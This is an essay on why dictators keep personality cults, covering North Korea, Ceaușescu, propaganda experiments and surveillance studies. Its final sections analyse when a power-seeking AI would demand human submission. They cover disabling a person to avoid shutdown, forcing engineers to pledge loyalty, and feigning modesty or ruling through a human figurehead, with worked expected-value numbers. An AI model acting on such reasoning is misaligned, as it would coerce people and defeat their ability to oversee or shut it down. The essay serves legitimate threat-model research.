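Nobody can run a reliable opinion poll in North Korea, so researchers question people who have escaped. Their answers are hard to interpret. If six in ten said that most North Koreans supported Kim Jong-un, that would be a high figure from people who had risked their lives to escape. But they would be estimating other people's beliefs from what their neighbours had said and done, and those neighbours had good reason to feign support.

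People who leave also differ from people who stay. Most of those who reach South Korea are women from the provinces near the Chinese border, where smuggled films and phones are easier to get. Many left because they were hungry or had lost their livelihood, not necessarily because they had stopped believing in the leader, but unbelievers presumably find it easier to go. If 70 per cent of North Koreans were sincere believers and an unbeliever were four times as likely to leave, only about 37 per cent of those who left would be believers. Anyone who surveyed them and ignored this difference would wrongly conclude that most North Koreans do not believe.

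Defectors' answers may also change after they reach South Korea. The country's National Security Law allows up to seven years in prison for knowingly supporting an "anti-state" entity, so a newcomer who still admires Kim Il-sung has good reason to keep it to himself, as Assad's admirers did after his fall. Defectors' accounts make it unlikely that everyone in North Korea is pretending or that everyone believes, but they don't help much in estimating how many people believe.

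### A dead man craves nothing

The worship of dead leaders offers a way round the problem of reading minds. The argument runs as follows:

1. Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il are dead, and the dead have no cravings.
2. North Koreans still have to worship both of them, at great expense.
3. Therefore this worship does not satisfy any craving that either man has now.
4. Therefore it continues because it serves living people.

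North Korea's personality cult is expensive. Byman and Lind report that Kim Jong-il spent $1 billion in 1995 on enlarging the palace that holds his father's body, while people were starving to death. The commission cited a later estimate of $200 million for 3,200 "eternal life" towers, about 400 murals and several giant statues.

The heirs also benefited. Kim Jong-il had no war record, and his right to rule came mainly from his father. In 1998 a new constitution named the dead Kim Il-sung Eternal President and made the body that Kim Jong-il chaired the state's highest organ. Kim Jong-un had even less experience when he took over at 27. Within four months he had published a treatise on his grandfather as the eternal leader, which opens the collection *The Revolutionary Careers and Exploits of the Great Comrades Kim Il Sung* (2024). His talk on his father's "eternal brilliance", reprinted in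 full in KCNA's *Kim Jong Un Publishes Talk on Day of Songun* (2013), appeared less than four months before his uncle's execution.

A dead founder is in some ways more useful than a living one because he cannot change his mind about the succession, blunder in a new war, or dispute what his heir says he wanted.

The fourth step still skips two possibilities. Worship can continue after it has stopped serving anyone, because nobody dares to propose ending it. Or it may serve Kim Jong-un by gratifying him. A man who craves deference might be delighted to hear 26 million people call his family divine, particularly when the third of the Ten Principles places him alongside his father and grandfather. The argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the dead leaders can't crave worship now.

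We can also learn very little from it about why the cult began, because successors may keep a practice for different reasons than the founder had for starting it. For example, the founder of a company may hang his own portrait in the boardroom out of vanity, and his successors may keep it there because it reassures the bank.

The evidence on whether Kim Il-sung built his cult to keep control or because he craved worship is mixed. According to the commission, he expanded the cult in the 1960s, after eliminating his potential rivals, which suggests he demanded worship even after the threat had passed. But he was still purging senior officials in that decade, and Person's *The 1967 Purge of the Gapsan Faction* connects the founding of the one-ideology system with one of those purges. The cult became more intense than Stalin's or Mao's only around 1972, when citizens began wearing his badge,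 and by then his son was doing much of the work of building it.

Kim Jong-il displaced the presumptive heir, Kim Il-sung's younger brother, largely by glorifying Kim Il-sung more energetically. Kim Il-sung may have rewarded this simply because he liked it. He may also have been thinking of Stalin, whose successors had disgraced him, and have wanted an heir who would never do the same. In that case he wanted fame after his death, and the tenth principle promised it by requiring each generation to pass on his achievements. A man of 62 can crave being worshipped after he dies. Kim Il-sung's heirs may be keeping up North Korea's rituals for their own reasons and still be giving him exactly what he wanted.

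### Kim Jong-un's own face

Kim Jong-un waited much longer than his father to add his own portrait to the walls. His father had done so after a three-year mourning period. In May 2024 state media showed Kim Jong-un's portrait hanging beside those of his father and grandfather at a new school for party officials. At a party meeting at the end of June, officials wore badges with his face alone. That October, state newspapers stopped using the calendar that counted years from Kim Il-sung's birth in 1912.

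A ruler who mainly craved praise would probably not have waited 12 years to introduce the new badges. The delay makes more sense if Kim Jong Un needed his ancestors' prestige while he was weak and needed it less once he had removed his rivals. *Why North Korea Survives* (Greitens, 2024) describes how he had meanwhile strengthened the party, whose purges, political commissars and disciplinary procedures help protect him from the army. But a ruler who wanted the badges only for protection should have needed them less by then, because he was more secure.

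The rituals also do not look like a way of finding out who is loyal. Baek (2025) finds in *Digital Architecture of Control* that the government has digitised and extended its surveillance. If the rituals mattered mainly as a source of information, better surveillance should have made them less important, and officials would not have needed another badge.

A third possibility is that the worship helps prepare for a succession. Since late 2022 Kim has made dozens of public appearances with his daughter, Kim Ju-ae, who is reportedly about 13. State media call her "respected", and official pictures show an elderly general kneeling before her. NPR's *'Like gods reigning over humans'* (2026) reports that eight of the 11 people the Associated Press interviewed who had left North Korea thought she was the heir. One of them, the former diplomat Tae Yongho, said officials follow the protocol with her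 that they once used for her father. The other three doubted that such a patriarchal country would accept a woman as leader. La Nación's *El heredero oculto de Kim Jong Un* (2026) reports that South Korean intelligence is trying to find out whether Kim also has a son, but still considers Ju-ae the most likely successor.

If Kim Jong-un's daughter is his heir, the badges bearing his face help her. Both earlier leaders died before she was born or soon afterwards, so her claim rests on being his child, and it grows stronger as his status rises to theirs. Kim Jong-il strengthened his own claim in the same way in the 1970s, by elevating his father. The timing fits, since she appeared in public before the badges did. But a ruler of 42 could want his face on a badge without thinking about his successor, and he still honours the two earlier leaders. A collection of his writings praising them came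 out in Pyongyang in the same year as the badges.

A child her age probably did not demand that a general kneel. Her father may have arranged it to show the country that she will succeed him, or officials may have thought it would please him. Either way, she is growing up with people kneeling to her, and she may come to expect it even if she never needs it.

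## Do personality cults keep rulers in power?

The Kims have ruled North Korea for almost 80 years, most of them with an elaborate cult. Nicolae Ceaușescu had one in Romania too, but he was overthrown in December 1989. If cults generally help rulers stay in office, that supports the control explanation, because rulers would have a practical reason to want one. If they don't, the explanation is somewhat weaker, although a ruler may still wrongly believe that his cult protects him.

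### Comparing many countries

Political scientists have much better data on how much power dictators hold than on how much praise they receive. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz developed the best-known measure of personal rule, which scores how far a dictator has taken power from his own allies. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists components of a later version, including whether the ruler personally controls the security services and high appointments, and whether he has created his own paramilitary group. Portraits and slogans do not count towards the score, so it is only an indirect guide to cults.

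Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that personal rule lengthens the life of military-led regimes but shortens the life of party-led ones, a pattern that Romania fits and North Korea does not. They also found that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis when a powerful dictator dies, yet North Korea's regime has survived two such deaths.

These results are about regimes, but a ruler may care more about staying in office himself. A party can dismiss its leader and carry on governing, as the Soviet party did with Khrushchev in 1964. A leader who makes the party depend on him may stay in office longer, even if the party loses power sooner.

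Grundholm's *Taking it personal?* (2020) found a related trade-off in a global sample of autocracies. Dictators who concentrate power become safer from their colleagues but more vulnerable to everyone else. In a conference version of the paper, Grundholm argues that dictators accept this trade-off because they think an uprising is much less likely than a plot. Counts by the political scientist Milan Svolik support that belief. About two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those.

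The V-Dem project, which rates countries' political systems, comes closer to measuring cults by asking experts how far a government portrays its chief executive as having extraordinary personal qualities or leadership skills. *Praising the leader* (2023), which covers 164 countries, found that a shift towards such claims often signals weaker courts and legislatures, though mostly not in liberal democracies. Praise may help a leader gather power, but a leader who plans to weaken the courts also has reason to arrange praise, so the plan could cause both.

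### Long rule can produce a cult

Suppose every dictator has a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, whatever he does, and everyone who survives five years then starts a cult. About 59 per cent will start one, and they will rule for 15 years on average. The rest will average less than three. Anyone who compared the two groups would find that rulers with cults last more than five times as long, even though the cults had no effect.

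Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing rulers who have been in office for the same length of time. Strong rulers can also make people praise them more easily, which is harder to account for. Baturo and Khokhlov (2025), in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, treat cults as both a result and a cause of personal power. They counted names in speeches at Soviet party congresses. In the 1920s, speakers mentioned Lenin, who was dead, seven times as often as Stalin. At the 1927 congress, 187 delegates mentioned Stalin 282 times. In 1939, after the Great Terror, delegates mentioned him 3,134 times. Kaganovich mentioned him 117 times in one speech.

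The same thing happened more mildly under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 until his death in 1982. On average, each speaker named him 1.7 times at the 1966 congress, 2.3 times in 1971 and 3.7 times in 1976. Two more mentions per speaker probably don't explain his long rule.

Baturo and Khokhlov also analysed 1,055 annual speeches by Russian regional governors from 2007 to 2023. Governors referred to Vladimir Putin more often after the arrest of senior officials in their own region and when his approval rating was high. The second result complicates comparisons between countries. Popular rulers are safer and receive more praise, so praise and survival would be correlated even if praise did nothing to keep rulers in power.

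Dictators can also survive a threat first and gather power afterward. *The Rush to Personalize*, which used data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, found that dictators gathered power quickly after a failed coup, but not after a failed assassination by outsiders or the start of a civil war.

*Founding Leaders and National Narratives*, a comparison of China, Vietnam and Indonesia, finds that political elites sometimes promoted a founding leader's image before he had consolidated personal power. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) recommend studying personal rule as a gradual process rather than sorting countries into fixed types. That should make it easier to see whether a leader's power or the praise for him came first.

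### Showing strength to people who are not convinced

Haifeng Huang, a political scientist who studies China, thinks crude propaganda shows that a government is strong, because broadcasting a news programme every evening to people who ridicule it takes money, staff and control of the airwaves.

The idea also fits much older propaganda. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post by Márquez, recalls the historian Paul Veyne's remarks about Trajan's Column in Rome. The column's carvings show the emperor's conquests in 184 scenes, but people on the ground can make out only the first two turns of the spiral. They can still see that Trajan was able to put up a column 30 metres high.

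The post also describes Huang's study of compulsory political education at a Chinese university. Only 8 per cent of the students said they studied for these courses even somewhat actively, so how much they remembered depended largely on how much they cared about their marks. After adjusting for academic standing, family income and party membership, Huang found that students who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government but were less willing to take part in dissent. Márquez notes that the mechanism is unclear, since good students may be better at judging how strong a government is.

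An experiment can deal with that objection, because the researcher chooses at random who sees the propaganda. For *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowdsourcing website in April 2016 and divided them at random into four groups. One group read a gushing poem about Xi Jinping by an editor at the state news agency, called "General Secretary, the Sight of Your Back and the Look of My Eyes". Another read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi. A third read a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers had enjoyed the state's widely ridiculed New Year television gala, and the fourth read nothing.

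Everyone then answered questions about the country and about joining a "collective walk", a well-understood code for a protest. The table shows how each group's answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, differed from those of the group that read nothing.

| | Poem about Xi | Attack on a critic | Report on the gala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the country | down 8.5 | down 5.5 | no clear change |
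| Interest in moving abroad | up 6.1 | up 6.8 | no clear change |
| Willingness to protest | down 6.7 | down 8.4 | down 5.9 |

Some of these differences are only marginally significant, but the 6.9-point fall in willingness to protest across all three messages is clearer. The poem made people think worse of the country and also made them less willing to protest. Nervousness about the survey can't be the whole explanation, because nervous people would have hidden their complaints too. But protest is a more dangerous subject than dissatisfaction, so caution may still have affected some answers.

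Wedeen's argument about Syria implies that the most absurd message should deter people most. The gala report, the blandest message, had the smallest effect, but the differences between the messages are too small to confirm her prediction with so few participants.

Huang thinks such propaganda can protect a government in the short run while using up goodwill it may need later if its control weakens. He measured only what people said they would do just after reading a single message.

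Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied actual protests. Their book *Propaganda in Autocracies*, which Huang (2024) reviews under the same title, distinguishes propaganda meant to persuade from propaganda meant to dominate. Like Wedeen, the Carters see absurd praise as a show of power, and they expect it from rulers who can rely on force.

The Carters found that, across autocracies, a burst of pro-government propaganda was associated with a 10 per cent reduction in the odds of a protest the next day. The effect halved every two to five days, so a government would have to keep repeating its propaganda to keep protest less likely, as personality cults do.

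In China, the Carters estimated that doubling official references to "stability" or "harmony", both codewords for repression, halved the number of protests that followed. Governments may use such words more when they expect trouble, so the Carters used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of the words from the circumstances that prompted them. Their result is good evidence that threats deter protest, but it is less useful for understanding cults because warnings about stability don't praise anyone.

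### Weakest when the ruler needs it

Leaders' portraits may have less effect than words. *The Effects of Authoritarian Iconography* reports a laboratory experiment in the United Arab Emirates that found no meaningful evidence that pictures of the country's leaders made people more compliant or supportive. The pictures may have made little difference because people there already see so many.

More threatening images have had some effect. *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda* (Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, April 2026) summarises three survey experiments. In Venezuela in 2020, some participants saw pictures that emphasised the government's power to repress. In Türkiye, some watched videos that projected the state's power, while others watched videos about nature. Among opponents of the government, the propaganda reduced stated willingness to protest by six to seven percentage points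 in Venezuela, and in Türkiye in 2022.

When the team repeated the Turkish experiment during the heated 2023 presidential campaign, the effect disappeared. The Turkish videos did make government supporters more willing to join pro-government demonstrations, especially during the campaign. In the United States, during the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, such pictures made the president's opponents more willing to protest.

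*Twisted tongue*, a 2025 study, found a similar weakness in China. It surveyed people in December 2022, as the government was abandoning its strict COVID policy. Crude slogans in favour of reopening strengthened people's belief that protest was righteous, which made the slogans less effective at deterring protest.

These results fit Kuran's thresholds fairly well. Before protests begin, a show of strength may discourage the few people who might start them. Once others are protesting, it has to outweigh the encouragement people get from seeing them. Propaganda may therefore help prevent a crisis but be of little use during one.

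All these experiments tested ordinary people, but the most common danger to a dictator comes from his colleagues. Researchers can't run the same experiments on generals to find out whether a cult makes them less likely to join a coup. If cults protect rulers mainly by keeping their colleagues divided, as Márquez suspects in Stalin's case, these experiments would not measure most of the benefit.

### Admitting a view without being identified

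A ruler's poll ratings could show whether a cult had won people over, if people answered honestly. A list experiment lets them admit a view without telling the interviewer that they hold it.

Suppose half of a large sample receives three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person reports only how many are true. The other half receives the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the president". If the first half averages 1.4 and the second 2.1, about 70 per cent of the second half must support the president. Someone who answers "two" does not reveal which two are true. The method protects people less well if all or none of the statements are true of them, so researchers look for harmless statements that are rarely all true or all false of the same person. They also need a large sample, and they can estimate support only for the group as a whole.

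The Carters used a version with three neutral statements in China, according to the Hoover Institution. More than 90 per cent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimate from the lists was between 50 and 70 per cent.

The political scientist Henry Hale combined a list experiment with a survey that questioned the same Russians before and after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He concluded that about three-quarters of the people who rallied to Putin were being untruthful in some way. The rally spread quickly, as television and social media gave people the impression that supporting Putin was now the acceptable thing to do.

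The three-quarters figure applies only to Putin's new supporters. If his support had risen from 60 people in every 100 to 80, 15 of the 20 new supporters would have been pretending to some degree. The other 60 would have supported him all along. Baturo and Khokhlov cite research that found his poll ratings largely free of bias, and both findings can be true.

*Implicit attitudes toward an authoritarian regime* used another method to get around insincere answers in Egypt, the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. About 58 per cent of those tested had positive associations with President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. Autocrats can have many real admirers, though this figure does not show whether propaganda won them over.

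### Dikötter's dictators and the fall of Ceaușescu

The historian Frank Dikötter makes a much stronger claim for cults in *How to Be a Dictator* (2019), a study of eight twentieth-century rulers. According to Quillette's review, also titled *How to Be a Dictator*, he argues that cults sustained these regimes and that doing without one led to swift collapse. He contrasts them with the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, whose leader, Pol Pot, kept his identity so obscure that people were unsure who he was, and whose regime lasted less than four years.

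But the Khmer Rouge fell to a Vietnamese invasion, which a cult of Pol Pot would hardly have stopped. Of Dikötter's eight rulers, Stalin, Mao, Kim Il-sung and François Duvalier of Haiti died in office of natural causes, while Mussolini, Hitler, Ceaușescu and Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia did not. All eight had cults, so comparing them cannot show how they would have done without one. António Salazar governed Portugal for 36 years with comparatively little display.

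As part of his cult, Ceaușescu paid for a biography called *The Demi-God of Romania*. Quillette quotes a common response to shortages, that if Ceaușescu only knew, he would go after the shopkeeper with an iron broom. If people meant this, the cult protected him by directing their anger at someone else.

In mid-December 1989 protests broke out in the Romanian city of Timișoara, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's forces fired on the crowds. On 21 December he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest at a televised rally, where part of the crowd jeered him. The next day the army changed sides and he fled by helicopter. Soldiers captured him, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on Christmas Day.

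Ceaușescu's cult did not stop Romanians from protesting in Timișoara, and in Bucharest one of its mass rallies gave his opponents a crowd and an audience. But he had ruled for 24 years by then. The cult might have helped him for most of that time and failed under unusual pressure, since the other communist governments of eastern Europe had been losing power all autumn. The same may be true of the Assads, whose government fell in 2024.

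### Did he believe the applause?

Ceaușescu seems to have thought the crowd would behave as usual, since he probably would not have called a rally and televised it if he had expected jeering. Quillette reports that his speeches used to meet such an embarrassing silence that the authorities played recorded sounds through loudspeakers, and that only plainclothes security men waved with any enthusiasm. He may not have known how much of the noise came from the loudspeakers.

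A cult can therefore hide opposition from the ruler as well as from his opponents, which is the dictator's dilemma again. The harm to him depends on how he acts on his mistaken belief. If he thinks everyone loves him but keeps the police on alert anyway, the mistake may do him little harm. Ceaușescu acted on his mistaken belief by standing in front of a crowd. But he knew about Timișoara, so he may have understood the danger and gambled that a show of support would save him.

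### The opinion of Comrade Kowalski

Adam Przeworski, a Polish-born political scientist who lived under communism, doubts that theories of this kind describe people properly. His *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022) illustrates the problem with a Polish joke. At a party meeting late on a Friday, everyone has given an opinion on American imperialism except Comrade Kowalski. When asked whether he has one, he says he does, but "I do not know if I agree with it."

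Models of autocracy usually assume that each person has a private belief and separately decides whether to reveal it. Kowalski's opinion fits neither category, and neither does that of an economics dean in Havana. When a friend of Przeworski's asked her whether she believed what Marx wrote in *Capital*, she looked blank and replied that it was in the programme, so she taught it. Przeworski thinks fear can become a habit that people no longer notice, and that someone who keeps acting on an official opinion may come to hold it, at least partly.

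List experiments have this difficulty too. They can make people less afraid to answer honestly, but they still assume that people have a definite answer to give. They remain useful for comparing what people say with more and less protection, though the more protected answer may not be what everyone really thinks.

Przeworski also objects that many models leave out what governments do for people. Average incomes in China have risen sixfold since 1978, and a family that has moved from a poor village to a decent flat knows its life has improved without reading about it in a newspaper. He suspects that manipulating information is "at most a fig leaf when things go badly", and he knows of no evidence that it has saved an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen. The experiments do not provide any, because a drop of six or seven points in willingness to protest does not show that a ruler would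 survive as a result.

His account of Poland suggests another reason why cults may matter less than they seem to. He writes that most Poles opposed communism, but nobody thought it could fall while the Soviet army backed it. The number of opponents began to matter only when people realised that the Soviets would not intervene. On this view, people may obey because they see no alternative, and a cult would add little until they saw one.

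### A useful cult may still be a craving

If praise does make people slightly less willing to protest, it will also protect a ruler who seeks it only because he enjoys it. Rulers with cults could therefore become common without any of them seeking protection. Suppose a hundred dictators all want cults out of vanity, but only half get one. If cults protect rulers, that half will tend to last longer, and most of the dictators who survive for decades will have cults.

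Even proof that cults were useless would not show that rulers craved them, because a ruler may wrongly believe that his cult works. Doctors bled their patients for centuries because they thought it helped. A ruler would struggle to discover this mistake because he can't see how he would have fared without the cult. He sees only that he has one and is still in power. His officials may also have their own reasons for continuing the cult. Huang suggests that bureaucrats used to old methods find crude propaganda easier to produce than anything subtler.

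Ceaușescu visited China and North Korea in 1971, and his own cult grew after he came home. He may have concluded that worship kept Mao and Kim Il-sung safe, or he may have liked the way people treated them and wanted the same. His last rally was a terrible mistake if he wanted safety, but that doesn't rule out safety as his motive, because people often misjudge what will keep them safe.

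## Would an AI seeking power for other ends demand submission?

Ceaușescu may have wanted applause only because he thought it would keep him in power. An AI system that cared nothing for applause could have the same reason to demand it. Whether it would do so depends on what it needs from people and what harm they can do to it.

The usual argument is that an AI might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. An AI with the goal of making paperclips could make more of them with more money and computers, and the same resources would help an AI with the goal of curing cancer. Neither could reach its goal if someone switched it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Joseph Carlsmith, who calls power "extremely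 useful to accomplishing objectives". Designers who are unsure what goals they have given an AI therefore cannot rule out that it will seek power at people's expense.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this fear confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the two go together in humans because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate others and so reproduce. AI systems have no such history. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

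However, the argument that an AI would seek power does not depend on it wanting to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person by pressing a button, pressing it is part of the best plan for fetching the coffee. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would build such a machine without safeguards. According to The Decoder, the safeguards he favours include built-in subservience to humans. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) predicts that even when AI research assistants are better at science than we are, "we will still be their boss".

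An AI might recognise that power would be useful and still decline to take it because of its other values. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) agrees that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might likewise see a use for making people bow but refuse because it cared about their dignity. Demands for submission are therefore mainly a worry with an AI that lacks such scruples.

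### Power over people

Even an unscrupulous AI would not necessarily want submission. Tarsney counts a goal as widely useful if an agent with randomly chosen final goals would probably pursue it. Power meets this test only in part. Someone choosing between a fleet of ships and a library of medical records cannot tell which gives them more power until they know what they want to do. Near-absolute power is easier to rank because it would be the best choice for almost any goal. Submission is useful for far fewer purposes, since it helps only an agent that needs something from people or has something to fear from them.

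Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things from power over people. A researcher who grows rich by curing cancer gains power to do things without taking anything from anyone. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about this kind of power. Bales thinks an AI might also want power over people, because they can work for it and because they can threaten it.

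Both reasons weaken if the AI becomes capable enough to do all the work better itself and to ignore human opposition. But a very weak AI could not gain power over people. Bales calls the range of capability between these the "Goldilocks zone" and allows that it may not exist, because any AI strong enough to control people may already be too strong to need them.

An AI inside that zone would still have alternatives to force. It could pay people to work for it, and Bales points out that trade can make the other side less willing to fight, because fighting would interrupt it. Displays of submission are also less directly useful than work such as repairing a generator, because they help the AI only if they change what the person submitting or someone else does next.

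### What could displays do for an AI?

An AI seeking power for other ends would most plausibly demand submission to discourage joint resistance. Suppose an AI runs in data centres that human engineers supply with power and spare parts. If one engineer cuts the power, the others can restore it, but if they all go on strike, the AI shuts down. The AI might make them begin every shift by pledging loyalty to it in front of one another. As in Kuran's model, each engineer would see the others obeying and wait for someone else to refuse first, so the pledge could work even if they all hated it.

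Demanding submission is worth the trouble only while the engineers can do serious harm and the AI can't easily find out who is planning a strike. If it could find out, it could remove the few organisers and leave everyone else alone. If it controlled the engineers' phones and email, it could stop them from making plans without gathering them in one room. Such gatherings are risky for any ruler, because the subjects might all stop clapping at once.

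An AI might also use displays of submission to choose its helpers. It might need people to guard its buildings, or to do things to other people that most would refuse to do. Human dictators can use absurd praise to find loyal or unscrupulous officials because they have few better ways to learn what officials are like. An AI may have better ways. It could give each helper a small job and check the result, and if the helpers had used it as an assistant for years, it might know what they had asked for in private. Once robots could do the guarding, it would not need to screen human guards.

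Of the three uses, complicity has the weakest support in the human evidence, since many of Assad's loudest admirers quickly abandoned him. A person who had publicly sworn loyalty to an AI might defend it for fear of being punished if it lost power, but he might also change sides early to save himself. The AI could control him more reliably by privately persuading him to do something he could never admit to. Either method is useful only if the AI still needs him and cannot predict whether he will betray it.

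An AI that still depended on people would also have a good reason not to make open demands. Thorstad remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly benefit from telling us its plans. Forcing people to pledge loyalty would come close to telling them. Bales expects people to retaliate against an AI that used force on them, perhaps by trying to shut it down, and to use any AI systems they still controlled. If several powerful AIs were competing, people might ally with one against another.

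A vulnerable AI might therefore do better to seem helpful and modest. It could even work through a human politician and let the cult form around him. If the purpose of displays of submission is to keep people obedient, they would work just as well when they honor the politician instead of the AI. An AI has the most reason to openly demand submission to itself when people already know that it rules them and could still overthrow it. That period might be short, or might never happen.

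### When would the demand stop?

Suppose an AI has reached that period and is deciding whether to make people perform displays of submission. To use invented numbers, say the displays reduce the chance of damaging resistance by 0.02, the AI would lose 1,000 units of value if people resisted, and enforcing the displays would use 5 units. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 units, which is more than 5, so the AI demands the displays.

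Later the AI builds robots to maintain its data centres, so people can do only 100 units of harm to it. The expected benefit falls to 2, which is less than the 5 it loses by demanding submission, so it stops.

A second AI is in the same position but also values the displays at 10 for their own sake. It demands them at first, when they are worth 30 to it, and keeps demanding them once it is secure, because they are still worth 12.

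| | Benefit from less resistance | Value for their own sake | Cost of enforcing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental want, vulnerable AI | 20 | 0 | 5 | Demands displays |
| Terminal want, vulnerable AI | 20 | 10 | 5 | Demands displays |
| Instrumental want, secure AI | 2 | 0 | 5 | Stops |
| Terminal want, secure AI | 2 | 10 | 5 | Continues |

While the two AIs are vulnerable, they behave the same way, so people living under them could not tell them apart. The difference would show earlier if the cost of enforcement rose sharply, for example to 25, because the first AI would stop and the second would carry on. The first AI would also stop if the harm people could do fell below 250, since 0.02 × 250 is 5.

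This is the first of the six tests that apply to human rulers, and it can go wrong with an AI too. If the second AI valued the displays for their own sake at only 2, their total value once it was secure would be 4, and it would stop demanding them despite its terminal want. The opposite mistake is also possible. If cameras and software cut the burden of enforcement from 5 to 1, the first AI would keep demanding displays after it was secure, despite having no terminal want, because the benefit of 2 would still exceed the burden.

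The size of the AI's goals also matters. Bales suggests that an AI with very large and long-term goals might treat even minor human interference as a threat. If resistance could make it lose 1,000,000 units of value, displays of submission that reduced the chance of resistance by only 0.00001 would be worth 10 units to it, so it would enforce them even if doing so used up 5. An AI could therefore look completely secure from resistance to everyone else and still have an instrumental reason to demand submission.

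However, displays could be worth less if the AI had other ways of preventing resistance. Suppose the vulnerable AI can spend 2 on surveillance that reduces the chance of resistance by 0.019. If the surveillance catches mostly the same plots that displays would have deterred, adding displays might reduce the chance by only another 0.001. They would then be worth 1 to the first AI, which would give them up even though people could still do it 1,000 of harm. The second would keep them because they would be worth 11 to it.

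Surveillance could also make displays more useful. Rulers can use cameras to check who attended a rally, much as Syrian informers could check for portraits. So we need evidence to tell whether better information makes rulers demand fewer displays, and for now that evidence has to come from human governments.

### Do governments that watch people closely demand less praise?

The best evidence that surveillance can replace another method of control comes from China. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts with a dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied people. The dictator therefore spends on welfare and public services for everyone, which keeps the mildly dissatisfied from joining a protest. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

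Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, which connected population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. A later phase added street cameras. Some places completed the system before others, so Xu could compare how spending and arrests changed in counties with and without it. Security spending rose by about 4 to 12 per cent more where the first phase was complete. The number of political prisoners almost doubled in counties with the new cameras, relative to those without them. Welfare spending and the provision of other public goods fell.

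Compulsory praise resembles welfare in that a government imposes it on everyone when it does not know whom to worry about. Xu's reasoning therefore suggests that there should be less compulsory praise where surveillance is good, but Xu measured only spending, services and arrests. An important difference is that cameras can make attendance at a rally easier to enforce but do not make pensions any cheaper.

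Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, found that across autocracies, more digital repression went with more torture and imprisonment, so new technology seemed to add to older methods of repression rather than replace them. This is compatible with Xu's results, since arrests rose in China too. The study did not measure displays either, but its finding is a reason not to assume that a government with a new way to control people will give up an old one.

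Iran shows how surveillance can support a demand for visible obedience. After the protests that began in 2022, the authorities installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that women kept defying the code in public. The government was using the cameras to enforce a public sign of compliance it had long demanded, although wearing a headscarf is not praise of a leader and many women wear one out of faith.

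In China, surveillance and praise of the leader have grown together. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes mass surveillance intensifying between Xi's rise to power in late 2012 and the start of the pandemic in 2020. His provincial party chiefs published their pledges to him in 2017 and competed to flatter him again in 2022.

Chinese researchers have also tried to measure loyalty by machine. In the summer of 2022, a national science centre in Hefei announced equipment that combined readings of facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductivity. The centre said the equipment could measure how grateful party members felt to the party and how far they obeyed it, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty*. Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge ‘Loyalty’ of Party Members* reports that the study monitored 43 party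 members on the centre's own research team. The announcement was soon taken down after a public outcry, but a text summary survived on the Internet Archive.

The centre wanted to use the machine to measure how well party members concentrated on political study sessions and absorbed them, so that organisers could improve the teaching. If it had worked as a loyalty test, party leaders might have used it to excuse members from the sessions. But it isn't clear that such readings could reveal loyalty, since an ambitious member may concentrate hard on a speech he does not believe. That autumn, officials were still reciting set phrases in support of Xi.

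North Korea is a similar case, since Kim Jong-un's government introduced badges of his face after extending its digital surveillance. These two countries make it doubtful that displays simply fade as surveillance improves. But surveillance may still have slowed the growth of the demands, and two famous cults are a poor sample of the world's autocracies.

Part of the explanation may be that rulers still learn less from surveillance than they would like. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would probably find nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. People also learn which words and places attract attention, and local officials adjust the figures they send to their superiors. During a banking scandal in Henan province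 in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red, falsely marking them as infection risks, to stop them from travelling to a protest.

An AI might avoid some of these problems by analysing the raw data itself instead of relying on local officials who wanted a promotion. It would still struggle to find ten plotters among a million people, and people would still change their behaviour to avoid detection. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a model to show that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also give citizens an opportunity to coordinate against the government. An AI with good surveillance might therefore still have instrumental reasons to demand displays of submission, and continuing to demand them would not show that it wanted submission for its own sake.

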